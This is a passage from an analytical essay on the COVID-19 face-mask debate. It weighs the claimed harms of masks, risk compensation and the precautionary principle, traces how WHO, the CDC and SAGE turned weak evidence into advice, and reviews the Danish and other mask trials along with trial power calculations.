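- The public may not use them properly.
- Masks may make wearers less careful, frighten people, and make it harder for deaf people and others to communicate.
- A mask policy may cause shortages for health workers, stigma for people who do not comply, and an early return to unsafe workplaces.
- Society is a complex system, so nobody can predict the effects of such a policy, and a government may find it hard to reverse.

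Lazzarino, Steptoe and colleagues (2020) raised more physical concerns in a letter to *The BMJ*, *Important potential side effects of wearing face masks that we should bear in mind*. Their list began with a false sense of security and people touching their masks. Telecare Aware's *Why 'masking up' isn't such a great idea* summarized the rest of the list, which included muffled speech that brings people closer together and breath that escapes upward and makes them rub their eyes. Masks might also make infected people breathe harder and so release more virus, and the damp fabric might keep the virus active and increase the dose the wearer inhales.

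These were all guesses about mechanism, the kind of reasoning that trial advocates ranked lowest when it favored masks. In the Science Media Centre's *expert comments about face coverings and COVID-19*, Lazzarino told the press that it was "not time to act without evidence". He also thought the risks of masks probably outweighed their protection, but he had no study showing this. He was right, though, that the useful question is how large the benefits and harms are, rather than whether they exist.

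The physical harms were small, as far as anyone measured them. In November 2020 a team of American and Canadian researchers concluded that masks have little effect on breathing or blood gases, often too little to detect, even during heavy exercise (UC San Diego's *Exercised Over Nothing*). Exercise may still feel harder. In a later Norwegian trial that asked more than 2,000 people to wear masks, 80 reported feeling silly as the only person wearing one, and 40 complained of problems such as fogged glasses, poor fit or trouble breathing (Scimex's *Wearing a mask could reduce your risk of coughs, sneezes, and more*). Greenhalgh saw no common-sense reason why a covering made from an old T-shirt should make people ill when the T-shirt had not, but this was a poor argument because people do not usually breathe through a T-shirt for hours. Researchers never filled the gap in the evidence that the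 trial advocates had complained about. *Downsides of face masks and possible mitigation strategies* (Bakhit, Krzyzaniak and colleagues, 2021) still found too little data to quantify all the adverse effects.

Greenhalgh had a better answer on misuse. A nurse who handles a mask carelessly may be infected by virus it collected from patients, but a shopper's mask collects mostly what the shopper breathes out, and any virus trapped in it has not reached anyone else. Javid and colleagues made a similar point about protecting the wearer, since a mask that is contaminated when it comes off has already trapped some virus. Greenhalgh thought it unnecessary to hold the public to hospital standards and feared that doing so would discourage people from wearing masks. She was probably too relaxed about washing. For low-income countries, she suggested washing masks with soap and water and drying them in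 the sun, which is much like the washing of masks by hand that was linked to more infections in the Hanoi trial.

The worry about supplies was serious in March and April. Greenhalgh and colleagues replied that a shortage is a reason to make more masks, and that the public could use cloth in the meantime. Martin and colleagues doubted that factories could catch up so easily when health services around the world were struggling to buy protective equipment. They also feared that people disappointed by cloth masks would rush to buy medical ones. By the autumn, shops in many rich countries were selling surgical masks cheaply. Greenhalgh and colleagues were therefore right that production could catch up, but this took up to about half a year, and in the first weeks the public had to rely on cloth masks.

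### Do masks make people careless?

The harm the two sides argued over most was risk compensation, taking less care because one feels protected. If masked people stand closer together or wash their hands less, a mask that works in the laboratory may prevent no infections in a shop. The idea comes largely from road safety research, where some people think that drivers with better brakes follow the car in front more closely.

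The Norwegian institute estimated that keeping at least a meter apart cuts the risk of infection by 80%, and that masks cut it by about 40%. By those estimates, someone who wore a mask instead of keeping their distance would roughly triple their risk, from 20% of the original level to about 60%.

In April and May 2020 neither side knew whether wearing masks would make people neglect other precautions. Martin and colleagues called the evidence inconsistent, citing a review in which people assigned to masks in one trial used less hand sanitizer, while four other studies found no difference in hand hygiene. Greenhalgh considered the worry speculative. She wrote that teenagers vaccinated against human papillomavirus, which spreads through sex, do not seem to take more sexual risks, although some evidence suggests that men who take drugs to prevent HIV do. In two surveys from Hong Kong, people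 who wore masks also reported more hand-washing and distancing, but she admitted that such self-reports are weak evidence, and careful people tend to do all three anyway. Javid and colleagues pointed out that nobody advises against washing hands in case it makes people overconfident.

In July, Eleni Mantzari, James Rubin and Theresa Marteau reviewed in *The BMJ* the evidence for risk compensation, the idea that protective measures make people more reckless. They found no evidence that cycle helmets, ski helmets or the papillomavirus vaccine had this effect. They also identified six experiments with masks, of which none found less hand-washing among mask wearers and two found more. They argued that the idea of risk compensation could threaten public health if it delayed useful measures, and that it should be abandoned.

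The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to review study looking at whether evidence suggests face coverings* collected comments from several experts who thought this went too far. Patricia Riddell, a neuroscientist, noted that most of the research had looked only at hand-washing, and asked for studies of distancing. Dingwall suggested that researchers had not found risk compensation because they had not seriously looked for it. The economist Flavio Toxvaerd argued that the experiments had not tested how people behave when those around them wear masks. Masks mainly protect other people, so a well-informed person has little reason to relax when wearing one, but does have reason to relax when surrounded by others who are wearing them.

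Later evidence favored the mask advocates. In a large trial in Bangladesh, people in villages that promoted masks kept slightly more distance than people elsewhere. Risk compensation would also have to be large to cancel the benefit of a mask that works reasonably well. If masks cut the risk of each contact by 20%, people would need 25% more contacts of the same kind to face the same total risk as before. If masks cut it by only 5%, about 5% more contacts would be enough, so the worry is strongest for people who think masks do very little.

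But people can also go out more because their government tells them it is safe. Greenhalgh wanted masks partly for this reason. On 30 April 2020 she cited an official estimate that lockdown had cut British output by almost a third, and said that masks would be better than staying in lockdown forever. On the same day Robert West and Susan Michie, who study health behavior at University College London, criticized the prime minister, Boris Johnson, for saying masks would give people the confidence to return to work, which they thought might create false reassurance. Martin and colleagues feared that employers would use masks to justify crowded workplaces. Greenhalgh counted the return to work as a benefit, while her critics worried that it would increase infections. Both effects are real, and a study that counts only infections would miss the benefit.

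### Deaf people, stigma and fear

Some of the burdens of masks fall mainly on a few people, so an average cost of 1 pound per wearer hides them. Many deaf people read lips, which they can't do when the person speaking wears a mask. Martin and colleagues also mentioned people with impaired sight, who depend on hearing speech clearly, and people with cognitive disabilities. Greenhalgh's rebuttal offered little on these problems beyond a call for urgent research on clear plastic visors, which leave the mouth visible. But in July, Simon Hodes, a reader replying to Greenhalgh and colleagues, mentioned reports of a Swiss outbreak linked to visors, after which people there were advised to wear a mask as well.

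In the exchange about stigma, the two sides were partly discussing different people. Greenhalgh cited research on tuberculosis, which found that masks stigmatize patients when only patients wear them, and that the stigma eases when everyone does. She admitted that she did not know whether this applied to covid-19. In the August article, Martin and colleagues worried about people who do not wear a mask, including those with a good reason. A rule that everyone must wear a mask reduces the stigma for patients but increases it for people who don't wear one.

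They also thought masks might add to a climate of fear, and Dingwall told reporters that masks would constantly remind people that human contact was dangerous. This fits badly with the worry about false security. Masks could frighten some people and reassure others, but frightened people are less likely to stand too close. Greenhalgh replied that fear was a reasonable response to a deadly pandemic, and that nobody had evidence on whether masks increased it.

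### Advice and compulsion

The April argument was for advising people to wear masks. Under such advice, people who can't tolerate a mask can go without one, and everyone else can take theirs off on an empty street. A legal requirement adds burdens that the third premise does not mention, such as fines, disputes over exemptions, and the loss of a freedom that people may value even if they would have worn a mask anyway. Its added benefit is also smaller than a comparison with no policy suggests. If advice gets 60% of people to wear masks and a law gets 90%, the law adds only 30 percentage points.

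Some governments went beyond advice and used the precautionary principle to justify requiring masks. Spain required them on public transport from 4 May 2020 and, from 20 May, almost everywhere in public for anyone over six, including outdoors. A group of readers who wrote to *The BMJ* about Spain accepted that precaution could justify advising masks on buses and in crowded rooms. But they thought it could not justify forcing people to wear them outdoors in the heat, where the virus spreads less easily and people are more likely to handle their masks badly. This seems right given what people knew at the time, since most of the evidence in the April article concerned people close together, often indoors.

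Martin and colleagues had predicted that even mild rules would spread, partly because organizations such as transport operators go beyond what a government asks. In Britain, rules for public transport did lead to calls for masks everywhere, including one from the British Medical Association, and in July the government announced that masks would be compulsory in English shops. By contrast, when the Norwegian Institute of Public Health updated its review, it kept the condition that masks be recommended only where less burdensome measures have failed to control infections, which works against this kind of spread.

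Greenhalgh answered the objection that a policy is hard to reverse by saying that an unpredictable system is no excuse for doing nothing, and that governments can collect data and adjust. Her critics thought national policy too blunt for that, and she accused them of confusing politics with science. But whether a government will withdraw a rule is a political matter that anyone recommending the rule should take into account. Later events partly supported her, since England dropped its legal requirement in July 2021, restored part of it that November, and dropped it again in January 2022. But these decisions followed the course of the epidemic rather than new findings about whether masks work, so they do not show that a government would give up a mandate because of an unfavorable trial result.

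### Precaution against masks

Most people know the precautionary principle as a reason to hold back a new chemical or technology until it is shown to be safe. Martin, Hanna and Dingwall objected that Greenhalgh had reversed the principle by using it to promote a measure with unknown side effects. If precaution means avoiding untested interventions, it counts against recommending masks.

Greenhalgh replied that "precaution" has no fixed meaning. It can mean holding back an intervention that might cause harm, but it can equally mean intervening when serious harm is already happening and the intervention might reduce it. Both uses aim to prevent harm, and she saw a strong symmetry between them.

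This is a good answer to the charge that she had misused the principle. But if acts and omissions are symmetrical, the principle cannot favor acting over waiting. An information security specialist who replied to the April article supported masks, but he described a fallacy he often met in his own field, in which people say that nobody understands the consequences and that precaution therefore demands the option they already preferred. Another letter to the journal, *More caution*, gave the example of Moscow, where the mayor had ordered people to wear gloves as well as masks in public. Anyone who accepts masks as a precaution but rejects gloves needs a reason for treating them differently.

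The break-even rule supplies one once it includes harm. Take the last row of the table, where 2,000 people wear masks for a week at a total cost of 2,000 pounds. Let *p* be the chance that they prevent one infection, as before, and let *q* be the chance that they cause one, through carelessness or dirty cloth. With each infection valued at 20,000 pounds, the masks pay if

(*p* − *q*) × 20,000 > 2,000,

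so *p* has to exceed *q* by more than ten percentage points. It is not enough to say that masks might help, because they might also hurt. The evidence has to lean one way, though it need not come close to proof.

In April 2020, laboratory studies and the best estimates from the pooled influenza trials pointed toward a benefit from masks. The evidence that masks increased infection came mainly from the Hanoi trial, which had almost no unmasked participants. This was enough to justify advising masks where the virus was spreading fast, but not in Norway in June, where even certainty that masks worked would not have made them worth the cost in the example.

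The same precautionary argument is weaker for gloves. They cost about as much as masks and are at least as inconvenient, but they don't filter breath, and people touch their faces with gloved hands much as they do with bare ones.

The precautionary principle can still guide decisions when the downsides of both acting and not acting are counted. A post on The BMJ's blog compared several versions of the principle. Because inaction in a pandemic also does harm, it preferred the version that governments had adopted to stop uncertainty from becoming an excuse for inaction on environmental threats such as climate change. The best-known wording of that version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage, so applying it still requires working out the costs. In *Fresh air unmasked*,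 Peters and Lawton (2021), two British hospital doctors who campaigned for protection against airborne infection, applied the principle to hospitals and care homes in particular, where transmission had been high and where the benefits of masks also compare best with their downsides.

The principle can also justify giving extra weight to the worst outcomes. A government can withdraw mistaken advice to wear cloth masks after a few months of wasted money and annoyance, but it cannot undo the deaths if it wrongly advises against masks during a fast-growing epidemic. This difference gave mask advocates a good reason to accept weaker evidence for recommending masks in April 2020. They had less reason to accept it for a legal requirement, which is more burdensome and harder to withdraw.

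## How health agencies turned weak evidence into advice

The World Health Organization recommended masks as a precaution before COVID-19. *Non-pharmaceutical public health measures for mitigating the risk and impact* (2019) advised countries on slowing influenza without drugs or vaccines. WHO's reviewers, a team at the University of Hong Kong, relied on the same ten randomized trials that Xiao and colleagues later wrote about. The pooled estimates were a 22% reduction in influenza for masks alone and 8% for masks with or without extra hand washing, but both confidence intervals included no effect. WHO still recommended that healthy people wear masks in severe epidemics and pandemics. In the spring of 2020, health agencies read much the same trials and gave very different advice.

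### Recommending masks without proof

WHO conceded that it had no evidence that masks reduce transmission, but it saw "mechanistic plausibility for the potential effectiveness of this measure". In other words, masks catch droplets that carry virus, so they might prevent infections even though the trials had not shown that they do.

The expert panel made its recommendation of masks conditional, a label for cases where the balance of benefits and harms was uncertain. Besides the quality of the evidence, it considered harms, costs, ethics, and whether people would accept masks and be able to use them. It expected no significant harm from masks, but thought they would be expensive in some places and might run short. So it recommended them to sick people at all times and to healthy people only in a severe epidemic.

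The panel also relied on cost and potential harm to judge other unproven measures. It recommended covering coughs and sneezes at all times, despite finding no studies of whether this works, because doing so is harmless and costs almost nothing. It advised against humidifying buildings, although some studies suggested that influenza virus survives less well in moist air, because humidifiers are expensive and can encourage mold. This reasoning is close to the break-even rule, though the panel did not put numbers on it.

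Its rating of the mask trials was less careful. Under GRADE, it rated the evidence that masks have no substantial effect on influenza as "moderate" quality. But the interval around the estimated 8% reduction ran from a 25% reduction to a 12% increase, and a 25% reduction would matter a great deal in a severe pandemic. WHO (2026) replaced the guideline and again recommended masks conditionally, this time for everyone in crowded indoor places during severe epidemics.

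### WHO's advice of April and June 2020

The reasoning of 2019 implied that WHO should recommend masks against COVID-19 from the start, since the disease was clearly severe. Instead, WHO wrote in guidance of 6 April 2020 that the wide use of masks by healthy people was "not supported by current evidence" and carried "uncertainties and critical risks". It left the decision to governments and listed points for them to consider.

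Two months later, the WHO changed its advice. In *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19*, dated 5 June 2020, it advised that governments "should encourage the general public to wear masks in specific situations and settings", including shops, workplaces and public transport in areas where the virus was spreading. Yet its description of the evidence had hardly changed. It said widespread masking was "not yet supported by high quality or direct scientific evidence".

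WHO gave four reasons for the new advice:

- studies of people who spread the virus before or without symptoms
- a growing number of observational studies of masks
- people's values and preferences
- the difficulty of keeping a distance in many places

None of these was a trial. The main new evidence on masks was a pooled analysis of observational studies, which linked wearing a mask to protection for people who lived with or had met someone infected. The masks were either surgical or made of 12 to 16 layers of cotton, much thicker than most homemade masks.

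WHO also read the evidence on spread by people without symptoms as mixed. In one Chinese study, 9 of 63 infected people without symptoms had passed the virus on. Another study attributed only 6.4% of cases to people who had not yet developed symptoms. WHO still believed that people with symptoms caused most transmission. It listed five likely advantages of masks and eleven likely disadvantages without estimating the size of any, so the list did not clearly favor masks.

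The best explanation for the reversal is that WHO had changed its question. In April it asked whether the evidence showed that masks work, and concluded that it did not. In June, as in 2019, it asked whether encouraging masks would be better than not encouraging them, and weak evidence can be enough to answer yes to that.

WHO was more open about this in its June advice to health workers. It recommended that all staff in clinical areas, including those not treating COVID-19 patients, wear medical masks throughout their shifts wherever the virus was spreading. It knew of no study that had tested this practice against the new virus, but wrote that the strong wish to prevent infections in hospitals might outweigh both the discomfort and the lack of evidence.

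The shortage also influenced the April guidance, in which WHO warned that public use of medical masks could take them away from health workers. In June, WHO still wanted medical masks kept for health workers and people at high risk wherever supplies were short. It now recommended fabric masks for most other people and gave detailed instructions for making them.

### How the shortage affected American advice

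On 29 February, the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, posted "STOP BUYING MASKS!", according to CBS News' *Amid Growing Coronavirus Concerns*. He said both that masks were "NOT effective" at preventing the public from catching the virus and that health workers would be at risk if they could not get them.

Many readers must have wondered why masks that did nothing for them would protect a nurse. A reasonable answer is that nurses spend hours close to sick patients and have training and fitted respirators. Adams did not give this explanation. His second reason would have been enough to justify his advice without the first.

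At the time, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also discouraged people without symptoms from wearing masks, as PolitiFact noted. On 3 April it reversed this advice in *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* (2020), which recommended voluntary use of cloth coverings in places such as grocery stores and pharmacies, where people could not easily keep apart. Surgical masks and N95 respirators remained "critical supplies" for health workers.

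The CDC attributed the change to recent studies showing that people without symptoms can infect others. This was a good reason to reconsider, because it made source control much more important, but the studies did not test how well cloth stops the virus. The White House science office asked academics how effective fabric masks were, but their answer, *Rapid expert consultation on the effectiveness of fabric masks* (2020), is dated 8 April, five days after the CDC recommended the masks.

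In June, Anthony Fauci, then director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, gave another explanation for the earlier advice. He said public health officials had been worried because N95 and surgical masks were "in very short supply", Business Insider reported. He later said that the mixed messages about masks had set back the American response, according to WNYC's *Fauci*.

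It is hard to know how much the shortage influenced what officials said about effectiveness. They may have sincerely doubted that masks helped the public, since the trials gave them reason to. But a request to leave masks for nurses is easier to reverse than a claim that masks don't work. Officials can drop the request once factories catch up, without admitting a mistake. To reverse the claim, they have to contradict themselves, and people may then wonder which statement to believe.

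### SAGE weighs the evidence

The British government took advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a panel of scientists and senior officials. SAGE discussed masks at three meetings in eight days, and its minutes show how its advice changed.

On 14 April SAGE concluded that the evidence did not support masks as protection for the wearer, according to *SAGE 25 minutes* (2020). Laboratory evidence supported masks for source control, meaning protecting other people from the wearer, but trials in other diseases had not found a benefit in practice. SAGE noted that COVID-19 differed from those diseases because people shed the virus before they had symptoms. Overall it called the evidence weak, "but probably marginally in favour of a small effect". It expected any benefit to occur mainly in poorly ventilated indoor spaces and around vulnerable people, with hardly any outdoors.

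SAGE left supply out of that assessment and considered it separately two days later. In *SAGE 26 minutes* (2020), it repeated that the evidence was marginally positive, but warned of a "net increase in risk" if public demand threatened the stocks of hospitals and care homes. This is much clearer than the surgeon general's post, because a minister could see that masks might help but that taking them from hospitals would do more harm than good.

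At the same meeting, SAGE decided that any new advice on masks would matter only when the government began to lift the lockdown. It also asked its modelers and its advisers on respiratory viruses to estimate how effective masks were, concentrating on the absolute risk of not wearing one. The chief medical officer would then use the estimate in a summary of recommendations.

### Riley's calculation

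Steven Riley, who models infectious diseases at Imperial College London, tried to supply the number in *Potential impact of face covering on the transmissibility of SARS-CoV-2* (2020), dated 20 April. His calculation has three steps:

1. In the pooled influenza trials, masks with or without extra hand washing reduced the risk of infection by 8%.
2. If people with symptoms isolate themselves, masks mainly prevent infections that people pass on before they have symptoms. These made up at most 44% of transmission.
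3. The reduction in the reproduction number (R) is therefore at most 0.08 × 0.44, or about 3.5%.

A 3.5% cut would lower R from 1.03 to 0.994, turning growth into decline. Suppose 1,000 people are infected at the start. After 20 rounds of infection, or roughly 100 days, there would be about 1,800 new infections per round without masks and about 890 with them.

Riley called this a "very narrow justifying scenario", because a 3.5% cut can bring R below 1 only if R starts between 1 and about 1.04. But masks can be worthwhile even if they don't bring R from above 1 to below it. If R is already 0.9, each infection leads to ten in total, counting itself, and a 3.5% cut reduces that total to 7.6. Riley's scenario was also quite realistic, since SAGE had estimated on 14 April that R was between 0.5 and 1 and warned that small changes to the lockdown could push it back above 1.

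Masks could also reduce R by more than the supposed maximum of 3.5%. If isolation had already stopped people with symptoms from infecting anyone, nearly all the remaining infections would come from people without symptoms, and masks would cut R by almost the full 8%. Multiplying the 8% by 44% makes sense if sick people go on infecting their families at home, where masks do not help.

Riley's own doubts were about the 8%, and he gave several reasons for not applying it to COVID-19:

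- People would probably wear masks more faithfully against a much more dangerous disease. In one of the ten trials, many households began using masks well after the first person fell ill, and the benefit was considerably larger in those that began early. A later reanalysis of that trial estimated that masks reduced the daily risk of infection by 27%.
- Families eat together and may sleep in the same room, and the trials did not control for this. A mask could work much better between people who meet only at work or in a shop.
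- The new virus might spread through a different mix of droplets and fine particles, and it probably survived longer in the environment.

The result depends heavily on this number. The table applies Riley's method to the 8%, to the 22% that WHO reported for masks alone, and to 30%, which he thought better compliance might have approached.

| Reduction in risk from masks | Reduction in R | Highest R that masks can bring down to 1 | New infections in round 20, compared with no masks |
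|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3.5% | 1.04 | 49% |
| 22% | 9.7% | 1.11 | 13% |
| 30% | 13.2% | 1.15 | 6% |

The last column unrealistically assumes that nothing else changes for about 100 days, but it shows how small effects compound. Even the smallest estimated effect halves the number of new infections by the twentieth round. None of the estimated effects would have stopped an uncontrolled epidemic with R at 2.4.

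Riley rejected the 8%, found no substantial evidence for a higher figure, and told SAGE that he was "unable to provide a numerical value". He suggested that contact tracers ask every infected person whether they had recently worn a mask, and then check how many of their contacts fell ill. Officials could have adjusted their advice as the answers came in. The evidence would have been only observational, but it would have cost little to collect.

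### "Small but not zero"

SAGE met again the next day and made a recommendation without the number. It now described the evidence as weak both for source control and for protecting the wearer, and as "marginally positive" overall (*SAGE 27 minutes*, 2020). It said the effect was "likely to be small but not zero" and that claiming a large one would be unreasonable. SAGE still recommended cloth masks in some higher-risk settings "as a precautionary measure where masks could be at least partially effective".

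SAGE limited those settings to enclosed spaces where people could not always keep their distance and came close to several people they did not usually meet, such as public transport and crowded shops. People would wear masks there for short periods. SAGE saw no good evidence for wearing them for hours among the same colleagues, or outdoors except in an unavoidable crowd. Hand washing, distancing and isolation remained more important because they had larger effects and better evidence.

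SAGE's view of the evidence was almost the same on 21 April as it had been a week earlier, when it thought that masks probably had a small benefit indoors. But it was now considering cloth masks in particular, which hospitals did not need, and planning for a time when people would again crowd into buses and shops. Because cloth masks posed less of a threat to hospital supplies and people were expected to have a use for them, a small and uncertain benefit was enough for SAGE to recommend them.

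SAGE acknowledged possible harms, mentioning that people with symptoms might go out in a mask instead of staying at home and that wearers might touch their faces more. It also thought masks might remind people to keep their distance. It had no good estimate of any of these effects, so it relied on judgment to decide that the benefits would outweigh the harms.

### The DELVE paper and its critics

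SAGE had asked DELVE, a group of scientists that the Royal Society had convened to analyze pandemic data, to summarize the evidence. DELVE sent it a paper in April and published a revised version, *Face masks for the general public* (2020), on 4 May. The paper's case for source control is that people without symptoms cause perhaps 40 to 80% of infections, that they give off droplets when they talk and breathe, and that masks, including homemade ones, catch many of those droplets. DELVE concluded that masks could reduce transmission if people wore them widely where they could not keep their distance.

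Each step had some evidence behind it, but little direct evidence showed that the three together reduced infections. DELVE found only two randomized trials in which sick people wore masks and researchers counted infections among the people they lived with. One stopped early and had only a 38% chance of detecting a 40% benefit. In the other, so few family members fell ill that the trial had a 9% chance of detecting a halving of infections. Trials this weak will usually fail to detect a benefit even if masks work.

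The second trial did find a 77% reduction when the researchers accounted for who had actually worn a mask. But the interval ran from 11 to 94%, and this kind of comparison loses much of random assignment's protection against bias. In April DELVE had told SAGE only that the trial "showed significant reduction". In May it explained that the result came from an analysis the researchers had done afterward.

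DELVE also added a study of a hospital ward for bone marrow transplants. The patients stayed in filtered air for longer than the incubation period of respiratory viruses, so they could catch these viruses only from staff and visitors. After the hospital required all staff and visitors to wear surgical masks, infections among patients fell by 60%, after adjusting for season and year. More than 98% of staff and visitors complied. This is useful evidence for source control, though the study compares the ward before and after a change, and a closely supervised ward is very different from public places such as buses.

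The group toned down its conclusions between the two versions. In April it wrote that masks "offer an important tool" and could have a "significant mitigating effect" on the spread of the virus. In May it wrote that they "could offer" such a tool and have a "mitigating effect". The later wording fits the evidence better, but SAGE had received the earlier version.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to review of evidence on face masks and face coverings*, experts disagreed sharply about the published paper. Javid and Greenhalgh welcomed it. Ben Killingley, an infectious disease specialist at University College London Hospital, called it "overly optimistic" and complained that it largely ignored studies of masks in real life. He admitted that most of those studies measured protection for the wearer, but thought the same principles probably applied to source control. He also accepted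 that masks might help in a pandemic, when people would wear them more carefully.

William Keevil, who studies environmental health at the University of Southampton, explained why laboratory tests can overstate how well a mask works. Researchers often clamp fabric into a device and push all the air through it, but when someone wears a mask, air can escape around the edges. He cited a report on surgeons' masks which found that when the wearer sneezed, droplets escaped at the sides and under the chin. Even so, Keevil thought a loose mask might stop droplets from traveling far, which could be useful on a crowded train.

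Lazzarino thought masks did more harm than good. He wanted trials of whole populations, or at least observational studies with comparison groups, before governments intervened in the lives of billions of people.

Simon Clarke, a microbiologist at the University of Reading, raised a stronger objection, that DELVE had too casually dismissed the possibility that masks would change people's behavior for the worse. DELVE had defended masks against the disappointing trials by quoting with approval the warning that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. That warning also applies to DELVE's reassurance that there was "no evidence" of carelessness among the public during epidemics.

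Some critics treated the paper as the official view of the Royal Society, although the Society had said in *DELVE group publishes evidence paper on the use of face masks* (2020) that the group was independent. Killingley and DELVE also disagreed less than it seemed. He said there was no good evidence that masks reduce transmission in the community, and DELVE said that masks could reduce it. Both statements were true in May 2020. A government would have sided with Killingley if it wanted proof, but had reason to side with DELVE if it wanted to know whether masks were worth trying.

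### From advice to law

The British government first advised people in England to wear face coverings in some enclosed spaces on 11 May, almost three weeks after its advisory group SAGE had recommended them. It made them compulsory on public transport on 15 June. From 24 July shoppers also had to wear them or risk a fine of 100 pounds, as Science Focus' *Coronavirus* reported.

In those weeks expert bodies still described the evidence differently. On 26 June, in *Face masks and coverings for the general public* (2020), the Royal Society and the British Academy called cloth coverings effective for source control if they were made of good materials and fitted correctly. Independent SAGE (2020), a group of scientists formed as an alternative to the official panel, also supported masks. But in its report of 17 July, a week before the rule for shops began, it wrote that the evidence was growing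 but "remains uncertain", and that more research on costs and benefits was urgently needed.

The government therefore went from advice to fines without a trial showing that masks worked against the new virus. SAGE had recommended masks as a precaution in certain places, which is a weaker basis for a law than for advice. The timing also looks odd, because infections were far lower in July than in April, and each mask prevents fewer infections when few people are infected. Riley's calculation gives the best defense of the timing, because a small reduction in R matters most when R is close to 1. In April the lockdown was holding R below 1, but by July shops had reopened, people were mixing again and R could easily rise above 1.

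## What the trials run during the pandemic found

When England began fining shoppers without masks on 24 July 2020, researchers in Denmark had finished the fieldwork for the first randomized trial of masks against COVID-19 but had not published the results. Another team had started enrolling people in Guinea-Bissau on 20 July. Trials in Bangladesh and Norway followed.

| Trial | Fieldwork | People | What the researchers did | Outcome with and without the measure | Published |
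|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | April to June 2020 | 6,024 | Recommended surgical masks and supplied 50 per person | Infection: 1.8% and 2.1% | November 2020 |
| Bangladesh | November 2020 to early 2021 | 342,183 in 600 villages | Gave out masks and promoted them for eight weeks | Symptoms plus antibodies: 0.68% and 0.76% | January 2022 |
| Guinea-Bissau | July 2020 to 2021 | 39,574 in 181 small areas | Gave each person two cloth masks | Self-reported illness: 1.45% and 1.74% | February 2024 |
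| Norway | February to April 2023 | 4,647 | Asked people to wear surgical masks in public for two weeks | Self-reported symptoms: 9% and 12% | July 2024 |

In all four trials, fewer people fell ill in the group offered masks. But only the differences in Bangladesh and Norway were statistically significant, and critics have challenged both.

### Denmark

Bundgaard, Bundgaard and colleagues reported the Danish trial, DANMASK-19, in *Effectiveness of Adding a Mask Recommendation to Other Public Health Measures*. They recruited adults who spent at least three hours a day among other people outside the home and did not wear masks at work. Danish authorities did not yet recommend masks, and fewer than 5% of people outside hospitals wore them, so the researchers could still ask half of their volunteers to go without masks.

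The researchers recommended that 3,030 people wear masks for a month and made no such recommendation to the other 2,994. Participants tested their own blood for antibodies at the start and end of the month, and they also took swabs. The researchers also counted any diagnosis made in a hospital.

Of the 4,862 people who completed the trial, 42 in the mask group and 53 in the control group caught the virus. The odds ratio was 0.82, with a confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.23, so the data fit anything from 46% fewer infections to 23% more.

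Some of those 95 infections were probably false positives. In an earlier check, the antibody test had given false positives for about one uninfected person in 200, which would be about 12 people in each group. The researchers excluded anyone who tested positive at the start, which would have removed some of them. False positives are equally common in both groups, so they make masks look less effective than they are. Without 12 in each group, the ratio would be about 0.76, still with a wide interval.

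### The dispute over the Danish result

Bundgaard and colleagues called their findings inconclusive. They warned against using the findings to argue that recommending masks to everyone would fail, because the trial had not tested whether masks protect people other than the wearer (source control). The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which published the trial, expected opponents of masks to misuse it. But according to an NHS summary, they thought it might be more irresponsible to hold back careful research because the results were less favorable than some had hoped.

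In the January letter *Mask mandates in light of DANMASK-19*, Matthews (2021) called the trial "well-powered" and argued that officials should recommend masks in crowded places but not require them. He compared masks to hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many people wanted to use against COVID-19 before trials showed that it did not help. Waiting had been right in that case, and he thought the same standard should apply to masks. He also wrote that the Danish trial agreed with 12 earlier ones in finding "negligible" effects, but its confidence interval included a 46% reduction in infections, so it cannot support calling the effect negligible.

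Reviewers at Johns Hopkins, however, blamed the result on low adherence and low statistical power. The virologist Julian Tang suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper using an RCT to assess mask use* that it reflected a "poorly compliant Danish population".

The data give little support to the complaint about adherence. In the mask group, 46% said they had worn masks exactly as instructed, 47% said they mostly had, and 7% said they had not. Among those who reported following the instructions exactly, 2.0% were infected, almost the same as in the control group. That comparison is no longer randomized and includes only 22 infections, but it provides no evidence that stricter use would have changed the outcome. People also overstate how much they wear masks. In Uganda, about 97% of people surveyed by phone said they wore masks in public, while observers saw about 1%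 wearing one (*Evaluation of a national program to distribute free face masks in Uganda*). The Danish participants may have reported their mask use more accurately, but no one observed them to check.

Another critic quoted by the Science Media Centre objected that participants read their own tests, and that people who felt protected might read them differently. Bundgaard and colleagues noted that laboratory technicians using the same test on Danish blood donors that spring found antibodies in 1.9%, close to the rates in the trial. This suggests that participants read the tests about as well as professionals, though it does not rule out a small difference in how the mask and control groups read them.

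The American College of Physicians' press release *Denmark trial measures effectiveness of adding a mask recommendation* (2020) summed up the result well. The evidence ruled out a large benefit to the wearer and weakly supported a smaller one, but was also consistent with no benefit. The release also reported the editors' view that masks probably reduce risk more through source control, which means keeping infected wearers from spreading the virus, than by protecting the wearer. That may be true, but the trial measured only protection of the wearer, so it cannot show which effect is larger.

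### How many people a trial needs

Whether the Danish trial was well powered depends on the effect it was supposed to detect. Let *p*₁ be the risk of infection without masks and *p*₂ the risk with them. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. The 7.85 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 80% power. Bundgaard and colleagues planned to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. The formula gives about 2,300 people in each group for that, which agrees with their own figure of 4,636 in total. They assigned about 6,000 because they expected some to drop out.

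But few people in 2020 expected a mask to halve the wearer's risk. If it lowers the risk from 2.0% to 1.7%, a cut of 15%, the calculation becomes 7.85 × 0.0363 ÷ 0.000009, or about 32,000 people in each group. The required number rises so steeply because the calculation divides by the square of the difference in risk.

| Fall in infections | Relative reduction | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
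| 2.0% to 1.0% | 50% | 2,300 |
| 2.0% to 1.4% | 30% | 7,300 |
| 2.0% to 1.7% | 15% | 32,000 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 10% | 73,000 |

The Danish trial ended with about 2,400 people in each group. If masks cut infections from 2.0% to 1.7%, a trial of that size would fail to detect the effect about seven times in eight. The reviewers at Johns Hopkins were therefore right that the trial was too small to detect the modest benefit most mask advocates expected, though Matthews was also right that it was large enough to detect a halving of infections.

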